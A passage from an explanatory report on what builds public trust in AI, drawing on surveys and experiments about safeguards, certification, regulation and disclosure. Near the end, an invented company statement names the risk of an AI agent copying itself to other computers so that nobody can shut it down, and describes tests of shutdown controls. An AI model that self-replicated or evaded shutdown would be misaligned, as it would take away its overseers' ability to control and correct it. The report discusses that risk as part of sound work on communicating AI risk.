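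There is even less evidence about whether trust grows when the public helps decide how companies and governments use AI. The closest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in which people trusted the government less after reading that they might be unable to challenge an AI system's decisions.

This suggests that people care about being able to challenge decisions. But the experiment did not include a version in which citizens had a right of appeal or a say in designing the system, so it can't show that participation raises trust. Participation could also create false confidence if officials ask for people's views and then ignore them.

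### What people say and what raises trust

The Melbourne survey asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had various safeguards. On average 83% agreed, and agreement varied little between safeguards, from 74% for assurance by an independent third party to 86% for a right to opt out of having one's data used.

These figures probably overstate what safeguards would achieve. Agreeing is easy, and few people would say that a safeguard makes them less trusting. "More willing" also includes people who would move only from strong distrust to slightly weaker distrust. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who said safeguards would increase their trust rose from 72% to 80% in the 17 countries with data for both years, while actual willingness to rely on AI fell in most of them. The researchers interpret the rise as a response to growing concern about AI's risks.

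The table compares what people said with the closest experimental evidence.

| Measure | Share who say they want it or would trust AI more with it | What happened in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 86% want AI content to be detectable | Trust in the person disclosing usually fell |
| Ability for a person to override or challenge the AI | 84% | Trust in government fell when people read that they might be unable to challenge AI; no test of adding a right to do so |
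| Laws and policies on responsible use | 84% | Information about legal compliance had little or no effect |
| Clear accountability | 82% | No direct test found |
| Independent assurance | 74% | Certification labels raised trust in some studies and not in others |

In two survey experiments on government AI projects, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest (*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*) told people about measures such as legal compliance, human oversight, fairness and technical robustness. This information had little or no effect on trust. People's existing attitudes, such as their trust in government and concern about privacy, predicted their answers much better.

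Evidence on whether certification raises trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that manages people's investments, cites research in which certificates had no effect on trust, possibly because people did not understand them. It also cites research in which seals on shopping websites raised trust, and a study in which labels raised trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that last result holds generally, labels raise trust most in less trustworthy systems, which would reduce R unless certifiers refused to label those systems.

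Zhou and colleagues also cite a study in which certification raised people's trust in a system before they used it but made them less vigilant. Lower vigilance may be reasonable when an expert has checked the system thoroughly, just as passengers do not inspect an aircraft's engines, but it is dangerous when the certificate covers only part of what the system does.

The evidence on regulation has similar gaps. In the Melbourne survey, people who thought existing safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI, but this correlation cannot show that a new law would raise trust. In Germany, the share who considered safeguards adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, although the EU had adopted its AI Act in the meantime. Few people in advanced economies knew of any AI rules, and a law can hardly reassure people who haven't heard of it. Some experiments ask people to choose between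 possible rules, which measures the rules they prefer but not whether they would trust AI more once those rules were in force. For example, participants in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared proposals that differed in their purpose, in who would write the rules and in whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a real audit or an enforced law raises trust in AI companies. The White House accord of September 2026 could make such a test possible. If auditors publish good results for some companies and bad results for others, pollsters could check whether trust in each company rises or falls with its results. If trust rose for every company regardless of its results, that would suggest people had noticed only that audits existed.

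Companies also have to tell people about their good conduct, though communication without that conduct would not deserve trust. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) reviews studies in which features such as accuracy and fairness affected how trustworthy people thought a system was, but trustworthy systems did not always win much trust.

### Reassurance and more information

The evidence doesn't support reassurance campaigns as a way to build well-founded trust. In the experiment on AI in government, good news raised trust only when the text left out the risks, and even then it made people feel less in control. The researchers advise governments to explain openly how they are dealing with such risks, but they did not test such a message.

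Giving people more information does not always help either. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, explaining how language models work did not make people more confident about when to use them, and in the news experiment, detailed disclosure did no better than a single line. Zhou and colleagues also cite studies in which people followed AI advice more often when the system explained its recommendations, but became no better at telling good advice from bad. Average trust rose, but R did not.

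Information helps some people. In the health experiment, readers who already understood language models became more confident about when to rely on them after seeing the cards, and the evidence for this result (p = 0.001) is much stronger than for the one on trust. People who dislike thinking through complicated problems became less confident. A warning may therefore need to include a simple instruction, such as to check a medicine's dose with a pharmacist, for readers who won't work out the implications themselves.

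The exact wording of a message usually matters less than campaigners hope. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, across 1,149 studies. The typical choice made a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, and for 28 of the 30, the option that was better on average could plausibly be worse in the next study. Including more evidence was one of the two exceptions. The studies measured persuasion rather than trust, but they are a good reason to doubt any formula for winning trust.

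### A mixed statement, rewritten

An imaginary AI company publishes this statement:

> AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer, but it could also wipe us out. We take safety extremely seriously.

It names no particular disease or danger, gives no probabilities or dates, and mentions no action that anyone could check. A better version, with invented facts and figures, might read:

> We expect our models to help scientists find new antibiotics, and we think there is a 50% to 70% chance that one will reach human trials by 2031. We don't know whether most households will be better off. We worry most about an AI agent that copies itself to other computers and that nobody can shut down. Our safety staff put the chance of this by 2031 at between 1% and 10%. These are judgements, and some outside experts think the risk is much higher or lower. People ask why we are still building AI if we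 believe this. We have stopped training larger models until a laboratory chosen by the regulator has tested our shutdown controls. The laboratory will publish the results on 1 June, and we will not resume if the controls fail. Until then, we recommend checking each step before you let our agents use your bank account.

The table gives the reason for each change and how well the evidence supports it.

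| Change | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names one danger and how it would happen | Specific risk cards changed trust more than a generic disclaimer | Moderate: one good experiment, on health chatbots |
| Promises antibiotics, not general wealth | Descriptions of concrete benefits raised trust in government | Weak for companies: the researchers tested only government services |
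| Gives ranges and says who made the estimates | Ranges cost statisticians less trust than vague wording | Moderate for statistics, weak for forecasts about AI |
| Gives dates | Readers can later check whether the company was right | Weak: no test of the effect on trust, and dates barely changed beliefs about job losses |
| Answers the obvious objection | Messages that answered the other side were more credible | Moderate, but not from research on AI |
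| Promises an outside test with consequences | 74% say independent assurance would make them more willing to trust AI | Weak: no experiment on real audits |
| Tells readers what to do | Zhou and colleagues' participants became more cautious but did not know how to act on it | Weak: the experiment did not test instructions |

The rewritten statement might well lower trust in the company, at least at first, because many readers would learn that its own staff see a chance of up to 10% that an AI agent escapes control. To test whether the statement makes trust better founded, researchers could randomly give people the original or the rewritten version, followed by a report that the shutdown controls had either worked or failed. The rewritten version would be better if it widened the gap in trust between people who read that the controls worked and people who read that they failed.

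The first statement requires no action from a company, but the second is honest only if the company has stopped training, accepted an outside test and agreed to be bound by the result.
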